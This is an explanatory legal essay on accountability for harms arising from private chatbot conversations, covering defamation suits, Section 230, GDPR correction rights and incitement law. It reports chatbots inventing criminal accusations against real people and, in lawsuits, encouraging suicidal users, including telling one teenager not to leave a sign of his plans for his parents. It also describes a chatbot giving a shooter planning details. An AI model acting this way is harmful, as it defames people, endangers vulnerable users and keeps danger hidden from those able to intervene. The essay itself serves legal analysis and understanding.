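# Accountability for AI harms in private one-to-one conversations

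## What changes when a harm happens in a private chat?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. The provider is the company that runs the service and holds its records. Most conversations have one human participant, and no other member of the public sees them. People ask chatbots about homework, taxes, symptoms, debts and suicidal thoughts. Some answers do harm by falsely accusing a real person, giving dangerous medical advice, or encouraging someone who is planning to kill themselves or someone else. Accountability for such a harm means that somebody can find out what happened, prove it, and get a remedy from whoever is responsible.

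US courts now face this problem in many cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed against the company in two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The law these courts must apply developed largely around newspapers, broadcasts and advertisements, which anyone can inspect.

### How one answer comes about

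A chatbot uses a language model, a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. In a process called sampling, software picks one fragment at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of picks, and an early one can affect all the rest. For example, a sentence that starts "The dentist lost her" is likely to end differently from one that starts "The dentist runs her". Providers can reduce the randomness, but consumer chatbots usually keep some.

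The user's question is only part of the text the model receives. A model retains nothing from one message to the next, so the software sends it the earlier conversation again at every turn. Many services also add stored memory. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, note that developers increasingly let users personalize their chats by saving names, family members and preferences. The provider also puts instructions before the conversation, which the user normally never sees. These might set the tone or rule out certain topics. The provider can rewrite them, or replace the model, from one week to the next.

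Two people who type the same question can get different answers, and so can one person who asks twice. Each answer is *individualized output*, written for one user in one conversation, and nobody else may ever receive it in the same form. The *transcript*, meaning the messages on both sides, shows what the answer was. Explaining why the model gave that answer requires the provider's *log*, which adds details such as the model version, hidden instructions and stored memory. Even with the full log, a rerun may produce different words because the model chooses its words partly at random.

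### What open communication supplies for free

When a newspaper prints a false story, publication helps the law in five ways that nobody has to arrange. Every copy has the same fixed text, and thousands of readers can testify to it. The person in the story usually hears about it, libraries keep it, and the paper or a rival can correct it in public.

Of these, the text survives best in a private chat. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record, with none of the protection the same words would have in a doctor's or lawyer's office. That makes it better documented than most phone calls. But the copies are stored in the user's account and on the provider's servers, where no journalist or rival can search them. They last as long as the user and the provider keep them, and King and colleagues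 found that some providers keep them indefinitely.

The only witness is the person using the chatbot, whom the victim may be unable to name. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation over chatbot answers that allegedly accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. To show that other people had received such answers, Starbuck cited his children and colleagues, two unidentified people who had approached him, and a figure of 2,843,917 users that came from Google's chatbot. In July, Judge Meghan Adams let the case go forward because a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff's story is possible at that stage (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Adams also warned that it could be hard to prove later that others had received the answers. The user figure is weak evidence because, unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage records, the chatbot produced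 the number through the same sampling process as the accusations.

Someone harmed by what a chatbot tells another person in private finds out only by luck. Starbuck learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot was tying him to a white supremacist, but according to the chatbot's own output, the falsehoods dated back to October. Ashley St. Clair, by contrast, knew what she wanted removed. She sued Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images that she says its chatbot Grok made of her. The suit claims that the images went out on the social network X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). St. Clair says she asked for their removal both publicly and privately.

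Public correction suffers most when the harm happens in a private chat. Starbuck posted on X asking Google to retract and correct the false statements, but fixing a chatbot changes only its future answers and leaves earlier users believing what they read. A newspaper, by contrast, can print a correction where the original readers will look. A chatbot provider could in principle search its logs and write to the earlier users, but it would have to find the accusation in many different wordings because the chatbot may phrase it differently each time.

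### One false sentence in four settings

Take an invented example: "Maria Lindqvist, the dentist, lost her licence for stealing painkillers." The sentence is false.

If a newspaper prints the statement, Lindqvist hears about it by lunchtime, probably from a patient. She can use a copy of the paper as evidence. She does not have to find someone who read it because, as Adams notes, courts presume that somebody read a circulated periodical.

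Lindqvist can still sue over the sentence if it appears in a letter to one neighbour. "Publication" in defamation law requires only one recipient other than the person the statement is about, as Eugene Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*. She may never learn of the letter. If she does, there is a physical copy, a neighbour who can testify, and a writer who knew what it said and who would receive it.

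Now a stranger asks a chatbot to recommend a dentist, and the answer includes the sentence. On Volokh's account, this is no different from the letter. But the stranger books with someone else and forgets about it. Lindqvist has lost a patient without knowing it, and no employee of the provider read the sentence or decided to send it.

Finally, Lindqvist asks the chatbot about herself and sees the accusation in its answer. She has the strongest motive to look for the falsehood and can easily find it, and she now has a dated screenshot of the exact text. But she has no claim based on that answer alone, because a statement made only to its subject cannot damage that person's reputation with others.

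She also won't reliably find the accusation herself. Suppose it appears in one of every 200 answers about her. If she asks twenty times, she has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of seeing it. If 10,000 other people each ask once, about fifty of them will see it. The numbers are made up, but the imbalance holds for any rare falsehood about a person many people look up.

### Three different gaps

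Complaints that the law cannot cope with private chatbot answers tend to run together three problems with different cures.

Sometimes the legal rule does not fit a harm that happens in a private chat. In US law, a false light claim, which covers putting someone before the public in a misleading way, requires *publicity*. This means the statement must reach the public at large, or so many people that the matter is sure to become public knowledge. One answer to one user does not meet that requirement, though Volokh argues that a statement that reaches many people separately could. Only a legislature or a court can fix this kind of problem, by changing the rule or reading it more broadly.

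In other cases, the law covers the harm but the victim lacks evidence. Defamation law applies to the answer given to the stranger who asked for a dentist, but Lindqvist cannot name the stranger or produce the answer. Access to the provider's records would help her, as would a duty on the provider to keep them.

Sometimes nobody knows that a harm occurred. Better rules and records do not help a person who never learns of the harm, so someone has to look for it, and the provider is best placed to do so. Case law cannot show how common these unnoticed harms are, because every lawsuit began with a person who found out.

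### Three kinds of victim

Which gap matters most depends on who is harmed. When it is the user, they or their family can often get the transcript, and the argument moves to what it means. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died after conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, led to another suit. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the full chat history showed it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A user in the middle of a delusion has a different problem, because the harmful answers may look like help.

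The victim may be a person the chatbot talks about, such as Starbuck or the invented dentist. This person took no part in the conversation, has no transcript, and has no reliable way to learn that it happened. Such victims therefore have the most trouble discovering the harm and proving it.

The victim may also be someone the user goes on to hurt. Someone wounded in a shooting knows about the harm at once, but has no reason to suspect that a chatbot played a part until the police or a reporter finds the conversation. The law is also least certain for these victims, because the provider had no dealings with them. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

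The same conversations can harm both the user and someone else. Kang (2026), in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*, reports on a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement. The mother's estate sued in state court and the son's estate in federal court. OpenAI called the two suits parallel, and their facts largely overlap, but the son's estate represents a user, while the mother's represents someone who was never in the chat.

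### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Before a US court considers the merits of any of these people's claims, a provider might try to invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under this statute, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Meta, which owns Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service itself is at least partly responsible for creating or developing.

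A chatbot's answer looks like the provider's own content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, takes that view, and Reason quotes him saying that a company that helped create the content gets no immunity. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. One objection is that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. A Daily Journal article responds with Volokh's point that human speakers also rearrange words they have met before, and nobody excuses their libels on that ground.

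The better argument for immunity is that users should bear the liability because the output depends entirely on what they ask for. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, makes this argument, but GZERO Media reports that Miers concedes it would be hard to prove in court. The argument has some force when a user types out a libel and asks the chatbot to polish it, but very little when a stranger asks for a good dentist and the chatbot makes an accusation unprompted.

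Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares two rulings that federal judge Richard Seeborg issued on March 24, 2026. Both cases concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, and Seeborg refused immunity, reasoning that Meta had created the language even though the scammers had supplied the idea. That reasoning goes against Miers even in the polishing case. However, it is a trial court's view of unproven allegations about advertisements, and in June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law barred the state-law claims.

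The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar conclusion in Germany, where Section 230 does not apply. According to Glyn Moody's July 2026 report in Techdirt, the court treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content and barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers.

Providers have been slow to test whether Section 230 protects them. Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit. Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot, had not relied on it in a suit that Fortune (2025) covered. One interviewee in that article thought this suggested that some companies doubt the defence would work. The question is still open, but according to a summary of an article by two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026), courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI early in a case.

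In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will now have to fight long and costly suits before they can get them dismissed. If a chatbot provider's Section 230 defence fails in one of the circuit's federal trial courts, the case could go straight to discovery, where the other side can demand the chat logs.

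## Is a false statement defamatory if only one user sees it?

A false statement can be defamatory even if only one user sees it, as with the letter about Lindqvist. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US law on civil wrongs that courts often follow, defines publication as communicating a defamatory statement "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed".

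Volokh, a law professor, applies the rule to chatbots in The Volokh Conspiracy. He rejects the argument that a chatbot does not publish its answers because each one goes to a single user and the next user may get different wording. He replies that the law has long covered personal letters, phone calls and comments in a former employee's file, which can be defamatory even if only one person receives them. The phrase "intentionally or by a negligent act" concerns the act of communicating, and whether anyone knew that the statement was false is a separate matter. The phrase protects somebody who leaves a defamatory note in a desk, where another person unexpectedly finds it. A provider builds its chatbot to send answers to users, so it will struggle to argue that it sent them by accident, even if its staff never saw them.

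Providers have not conceded the point. In a brief for a Georgia case, OpenAI (2023) argued that there had been "no publication", but the judge later ruled for the company on other grounds. Google argued more narrowly against Starbuck, assuming for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory but objecting that Starbuck had not identified who received it. Neither case therefore tested Volokh's argument directly, though the argument fits the older cases on letters and phone calls well.

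### Claims that do need an audience

Claims for disclosure of private facts, which cover true but intimate information, require publicity, as false light claims do. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells one user that a neighbour has HIV. The neighbour cannot sue for defamation, because the statement is true, and probably cannot sue for disclosure of private facts, because telling one person is not publicity.

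Volokh supports adding many separate answers together by noting that a website's readers also arrive one at a time, and that US copyright law treats a performance as public even if people receive it in different places at different times. The comparison works well for an accusation that a chatbot repeats to almost everyone who asks, but less well for one that appears in one answer out of 200, because a website shows everyone the same page that anybody can check. A plaintiff in the latter case would need a count of the answers, which only the provider could supply.

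### Finding a reader

A defamation plaintiff has to prove that someone else received the statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, found such people because they were its customers. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued the company, but former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that it had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices.

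The falsehoods appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results. One customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025, according to the complaint that Volokh quotes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River can therefore identify someone who saw the statements, a date and a loss. But it learned of them only because people who cancel a contract usually give a reason. A homeowner who read the same summary before contacting the company would have called someone else, and Wolf River would not have known.

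James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, also found witnesses. He is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews that allegedly called him a convicted murderer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed in October, names people who he says saw the same or similar results. Such witnesses are probably easier to find for search summaries than for chats, since many people type similar short queries about a person and see an answer without asking for one.

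Someone without such witnesses might ask a friend to query the chatbot. US courts often refuse claims over a statement that the plaintiff invited, because they treat the plaintiff as having consented to it. The Restatement allows some claims by people who were honestly investigating what others are hearing about them, but a friend who knows that the query is a test is also a poor witness because the friend may never have believed the answer.

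### When the only reader did not believe it

This problem arose in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

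Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and could not read it. Riehl kept trying, and eventually ChatGPT produced a summary saying the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation as its treasurer and chief financial officer. The real lawsuit alleged that the attorney general had harassed the foundation over its politics. Riehl already had a press release about the case and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Within about 90 minutes, he established that the summary was false.

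The court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. It gave three separate grounds:

- *Meaning.* A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of actual facts. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.
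- *Fault.* Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make errors was itself negligent. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.
- *Damages.* Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

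None of this depended on a rule that one reader is too few, but Riehl's opinion was decisive because he was the only reader. If a newspaper prints a libel, one sceptical subscriber proves very little, because thousands of others may have believed it. Riehl was also about as well placed to spot the error as anyone could be. Unlike Riehl, someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a dentist has no press release to compare with the answer.

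The case is also a poor guide because Walters fought it badly. Eric Goldman argues in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters should have dropped the suit once he had admitted to suffering no damage, and that the ruling therefore offers only limited guidance. Neither other Georgia trial courts nor courts elsewhere have to follow it.

### How far a disclaimer goes

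Providers would most like other courts to adopt the part of *Walters* on disclaimers. Almost every chatbot displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Goldman points out that if this warning is enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing one.

Walters argued that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who starts with "I don't know if this is true or not, but", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Volokh likewise argues that a statement can defame someone even when readers know there is a considerable risk of error. *Large Libel Models*, a collection of his posts at Reason, notes that errors can become more dangerous as models improve, because users learn to trust them. A commentary from the think tank AEI defends the Georgia ruling as good policy, arguing that it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and gives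 journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them.

The AEI argument is stronger for error reduction than for warnings. A provider can add a warning at almost no cost, and the warning does not tell a reader which sentence is false. Doubting a statement doesn't prevent the harm either. Wolf River's customer with the $150,000 contract left even after the chief executive personally assured them that Google was wrong. A suspicion that one of two dentists stole painkillers is enough to make someone choose the other.

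Later rulings have given disclaimers less weight than the Georgia court did. In Keene's case, Google argued that its AI Overviews were not statements of fact because a notice warned that AI "may include mistakes". Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, treating whether a disclaimer had even appeared as a factual dispute. The Munich court that ruled against Google over two publishers went further, finding that telling users to double-check AI results does not remove liability for them, according to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026). The Munich order is preliminary, and German law has no equivalent of the American rules on actual malice.

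### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's suit tests what a plaintiff can do when he alleges many readers but can name hardly any. It concerns 22 outputs dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Many accuse him of sexual assault or abuse, four place him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and the last describes him shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that when Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson told reporters that most of the allegations concerned Bard, an older chatbot whose errors the company had addressed in 2023. But the Bard statements are only background in the suit, and Starbuck is not seeking damages for them.

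Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, partly for lack of recipients. Its best argument was that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot's own count of about 2.8 million recipients even though, by his account, the chatbot constantly invented things about him. Adams refused to discard the figure. He found it at least possible that the system tracked which users it had told, that it had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into answering, and that was enough at this stage.

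Adams acknowledged that the 22 outputs might have reached nobody except Starbuck, in which case he could not sue over them. But the alleged figure of 2.8 million users allowed her to infer that at least some other people had seen the same accusations. If discovery shows that the chatbot made the figure up, Starbuck will have to rely on his children, his colleagues and the two unidentified people. One of the two, a woman, asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and the other told him they believed he had taken part in the riot. Adams accepted both as recipients, but only for the statements they received. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer admitted that Google would want to question these people under oath and that this would probably be a problem. Adams gave the same warning.

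Adams also explained why *Walters* did not help Google. The Georgia court ruled after discovery, with a full record of what Riehl had read, known and believed. Adams had no such record, and she declined to assume which disclaimers Google had shown to which users because neither side had put them in evidence. The test under Delaware law is also whether a recipient would understand the accusation as defamatory, not whether the recipient believed it. A Delaware plaintiff could therefore still have a claim even if the reader was as sceptical as Riehl, although the claim would be small if nobody else saw the statement.

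Adams was ruling on the pleadings, so she had to take Starbuck's allegations as true. She did not find that Google defamed him, and she expressly took no position on whether his claim would succeed. Delaware's pleading standard is also unusually easy to meet, as Volokh and Bambauer discuss in *Can AI Libel You?*. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which Adams places between possible and probable. A federal judge might well have rejected the 2.8 million figure. For that reason, Durkin's ruling in *Keene* may be more useful to future plaintiffs, even though it attracted less attention.

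### Notice and actual malice

Both sides agree for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so besides proving that somebody read the statement, he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Under the rule Adams applied, a plaintiff must show that particular people responsible for the publication knew that it was false or acted recklessly. Showing that the company as a whole should have known is not enough. In a case against a newspaper, the plaintiff asks what the reporter and editor believed when they ran the story, but no one at Google read the 22 outputs before they appeared.

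A plaintiff can supply the missing evidence of knowledge by sending a letter of complaint, which notifies identifiable employees that a particular accusation is false. If they could stop the accusation but don't, the plaintiff can argue that they knew about every later repetition. Starbuck wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs came two days after the second letter. In *Walters*, by contrast, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect a false answer about Walters.

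The letters might still prove less than Starbuck needs. Neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know what they contained, but she accepted that they might have identified the same falsehoods. The letters predate all 22 outputs, so this would be possible only if the chatbot had made those accusations before. The letters also went to Google's legal department, and Google says its lawyers are not the people responsible for the chatbot's answers. Adams left that issue for discovery, remarking that running such a system is surely a team effort.

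Starbuck's second theory is that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame conservatives. His evidence is chatbot output to that effect. Adams allowed this output for the same reason as the user count, but called the theory sensational. The output deserves even less weight than the count, because a model has no general ability to report why its makers built it as they did. Google says leading prompts produced the output.

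Individualized output also complicates notice, as Bot Mutiny's account of the *Keene* complaint illustrates. Keene says he complained to Google in May and June 2025 about claims that he was serving a life sentence, and that Google privately apologized for an unknown error. In June 2026 an AI Overview allegedly repeated that he was serving life without parole. That is good evidence that Google failed to act on a known falsehood. But the lawsuit also covers an Overview from July 2026 that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and one from September that called him a former drug "kingpin". His 2025 complaints concerned other accusations, so to use them here, Keene would have to persuade the court that a company that knows its system keeps inventing crimes for one man is reckless about new false accusations against him.

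Notice is more useful when the company can easily check it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes suits by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X, which Volokh counts as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities, but it did not decide the fraud claims, and he settled without admitting them. Both companies' AI systems nevertheless cited a court ruling as finding fraud, and allegedly kept doing so after he reported the mistake. Anyone at either company could have compared the answer with the court record in a few minutes. But the agency really had accused him of fraud, so a jury may think the error did little extra damage.

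### Private people and businesses

A plaintiff who is not a public figure has less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court allowed states to hold publishers liable to private people without proof of actual malice, as long as there is some fault. Most states require only negligence, so the hypothetical dentist would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, but not what any particular employee knew.

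Walters lost on negligence because he gave the court no standard of care by which to judge OpenAI. Goldman worries that courts may measure providers against industry practice, which would let the largest provider largely set its own standard, while a smaller one with less money may fail to meet it. A plaintiff can avoid some of this argument by pointing to a specific lapse, such as a complaint that the provider received and ignored.

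Wolf River may become the best test of these questions, since it appears to be a private figure with losses it can document. For this reason, Volokh considers its case considerably stronger than earlier ones. The company told Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in the previous year, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court in June, but on January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. He did not rule on the merits of the case.

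The privacy of a chatbot answer may even help a plaintiff like the dentist. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting agency had wrongly told five subscribers, who had agreed to keep the report confidential, that a builder was bankrupt. The Supreme Court let the builder recover punitive damages and presumed damages, which require no proof of a specific loss, without proving actual malice. The Constitution would have required that proof if the report had involved a matter of public concern, but the lead opinion held that it did not, partly because so few people could see it. An accusation about a local dentist in one person's chat looks more like that credit report than like a newspaper story.

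### England asks about harm instead

In English law, a defamation claimant does not have to prove negligence or malice, and the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. Harm is harder for the claimant to establish. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must prove serious harm with facts about the statement's actual impact, because the words alone are not enough.

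A single reader can still be enough, depending on who that reader is. In *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), the High Court explained that in small-scale cases it matters more who received the statement than how many people did. A chatbot's false answer about a dentist could end her career if the person asking is a hospital's hiring manager. If a stranger asks and books elsewhere, she has lost one patient, and a court would probably not call that serious. English judges also stop cases that are too small to justify the expense. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), the Court of Appeal ended a suit over an online article that only five people in England had opened, three of them connected with the claimant.

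If fifty strangers each got the accusation in slightly different words, the answers together might do the dentist serious harm. But English law generally treats each publication as a separate claim, and it is unclear whether she could add up fifty answers that nobody can show her. Wolf River would have a much easier time because it can point to a named contract and a price.

### Getting the answer corrected

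Many victims want the chatbot to stop more than they want money. German courts can order this quickly. The two Munich publishers first sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and ASIS International reports that Google did not correct the summaries. The court then issued its injunction, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. American courts are far more reluctant to prohibit speech, especially before a final judgment that it is false. US defamation law also generally imposes no separate duty to correct. Georgia's rule on punitive damages gives the victim a reason to ask for a correction. The provider may still refuse, although the refusal can become evidence of malice.

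Correcting one fact inside a language model is also hard, because the model doesn't store it as a sentence that someone could edit. Providers can filter the output instead. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Such a filter blocks the libel, but it also blocks true statements about Hood and about anyone else with his name.

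The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a different route. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, without requiring publication, malice or damage to reputation. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. He was the only reader, so that answer alone would give him no claim in US defamation law. But the privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Disclaimers also give companies less protection under the GDPR. A task force of European regulators concluded in 2024 that warning users about errors is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy rule.

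The right is hard to enforce. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can demand changes to a chatbot service's output but not to the underlying model. On that view, a victim might only be able to have the false statement filtered out.

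Still, under the GDPR, a company that corrects or deletes personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If chatbot users count as recipients, a provider would have to search for the fifty people who read the false statement about the dentist and tell them it was wrong, which defamation law does not require. Providers would surely argue that the effort is disproportionate, and the search would mean going through other people's conversations.

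Accuracy claims can also lead to damages. In *Aven v Orbis* (2020), the High Court in London awarded two businessmen £18,000 each under an earlier UK data protection statute, over an inaccurate allegation in a memo from the dossier on Donald Trump. The former British spy Christopher Steele compiled the dossier, and his firm had itself given the memo to only a few people. Among US states, California comes closest to this. Its residents can ask large businesses to correct inaccurate personal information and can complain to a regulator if a business refuses, but the privacy statute does not let them sue.

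## When is a chatbot's encouragement of violence or suicide unlawful?

Defamation law can cover a statement with only one reader, since courts have long applied it to letters, but the best-known American rule on encouraging violence comes from a speech at a rally. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to a rally, where he warned that there might have to be "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, but the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

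The First Amendment does not protect *incitement*, which is speech that meets all four elements of this test: intent, direction to a lawless act, imminence and likelihood. The test matters for chatbots only if their answers count as protected speech in the first place, which is still in dispute.

### The Brandenburg test in a private chat

Suppose a prosecutor tried to apply the test to a chatbot that had talked with one person for several weeks.

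Intent would be the first obstacle. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court let states punish people who make threats recklessly, but noted that incitement requires intent. A language model picks each piece of text according to probabilities, and the law has no settled way to find an intention in that process. The transcript may not settle the question either. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) reports that the complaint in Adam Raine's case quotes ChatGPT telling him that he did not "owe" his parents survival. OpenAI says ChatGPT also repeatedly urged him to seek help. A jury could ask which message a person meant, but each of the chatbot's messages may simply be what the model was likely to produce at that point in the conversation.

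The speech must also be directed to a *lawless* act, and suicide is generally not a crime in the United States, so the test, taken literally, does not cover encouraging suicide. Violence is a crime, but a chatbot can help with it without advocating it. Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting, asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it takes to get media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Answering such questions does not urge anybody to shoot, though it may be reckless or worse.

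Of the requirements for incitement, imminence fits chatbot conversations worst. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), a man at an antiwar protest shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because he had at most urged lawbreaking at some indefinite future time. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a civil rights leader had told a crowd that people who broke a boycott would have their necks broken. The Court held that his speech was protected, noting that the violence on record came weeks or months later.

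Some chatbot messages would meet even this strict test. Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. According to his family's complaint, which Ayanian quotes, ChatGPT replied by telling him to "rest easy" and that he "did good". But the test would cover only the messages from that night, and the chatbot may have had more influence on his decision in the weeks before.

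The likelihood that someone will act is easier to judge for one person than for a crowd, since the chat log may record the user's plans and changes in mood. Even so, many people who talk about violence or suicide never act. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) summarizes an analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users, in which chatbots often encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Those users had come to serious harm, so the study cannot show what share of people who receive such messages act on them.

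The reason for requiring imminence also depends on an audience. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic version in *Whitney v. California* (1927), where he argued that the remedy for a harmful idea is more speech if there is time to answer it. At a rally, somebody can heckle the speaker or calm an angry friend, and a newspaper can reply the next morning. In a private chat, there may be months to reply, but nobody else knows that a reply is needed.

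The chatbot may even help keep the conversation private. According to McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill*, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his parents might see it and stop him. ChatGPT told him not to, and he didn't. Time can make a private conversation more dangerous, whereas on Brandeis's reasoning it makes a public speech less so.

### Crimes that need only one listener

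Criminal law has other rules for privately urging someone to commit a crime. *Solicitation* is asking another person to commit a crime, intending that they do it. The asker is guilty even if the other person refuses, and the crime need not be imminent. Someone who tries to hire a killer for next spring has already committed solicitation. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions or requests for them.

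*Aiding and abetting* is helping or encouraging someone to commit a crime. In Florida, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that another person then commits or attempts is as responsible as the perpetrator, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Aiding and abetting fits the answers Ikner received better than incitement does, because factual answers can help an attacker without urging an attack. It also matters little that he could have found the same facts elsewhere, since a getaway driver is an accomplice even if the robber could have escaped another way.

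The best-known American case on written help with a murder is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). James Perry killed three people in 1993 after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and McHugh reports that he followed at least 20 of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed, holding that *Brandenburg* does not protect a publisher that intentionally helps people commit murder. Paladin later settled.

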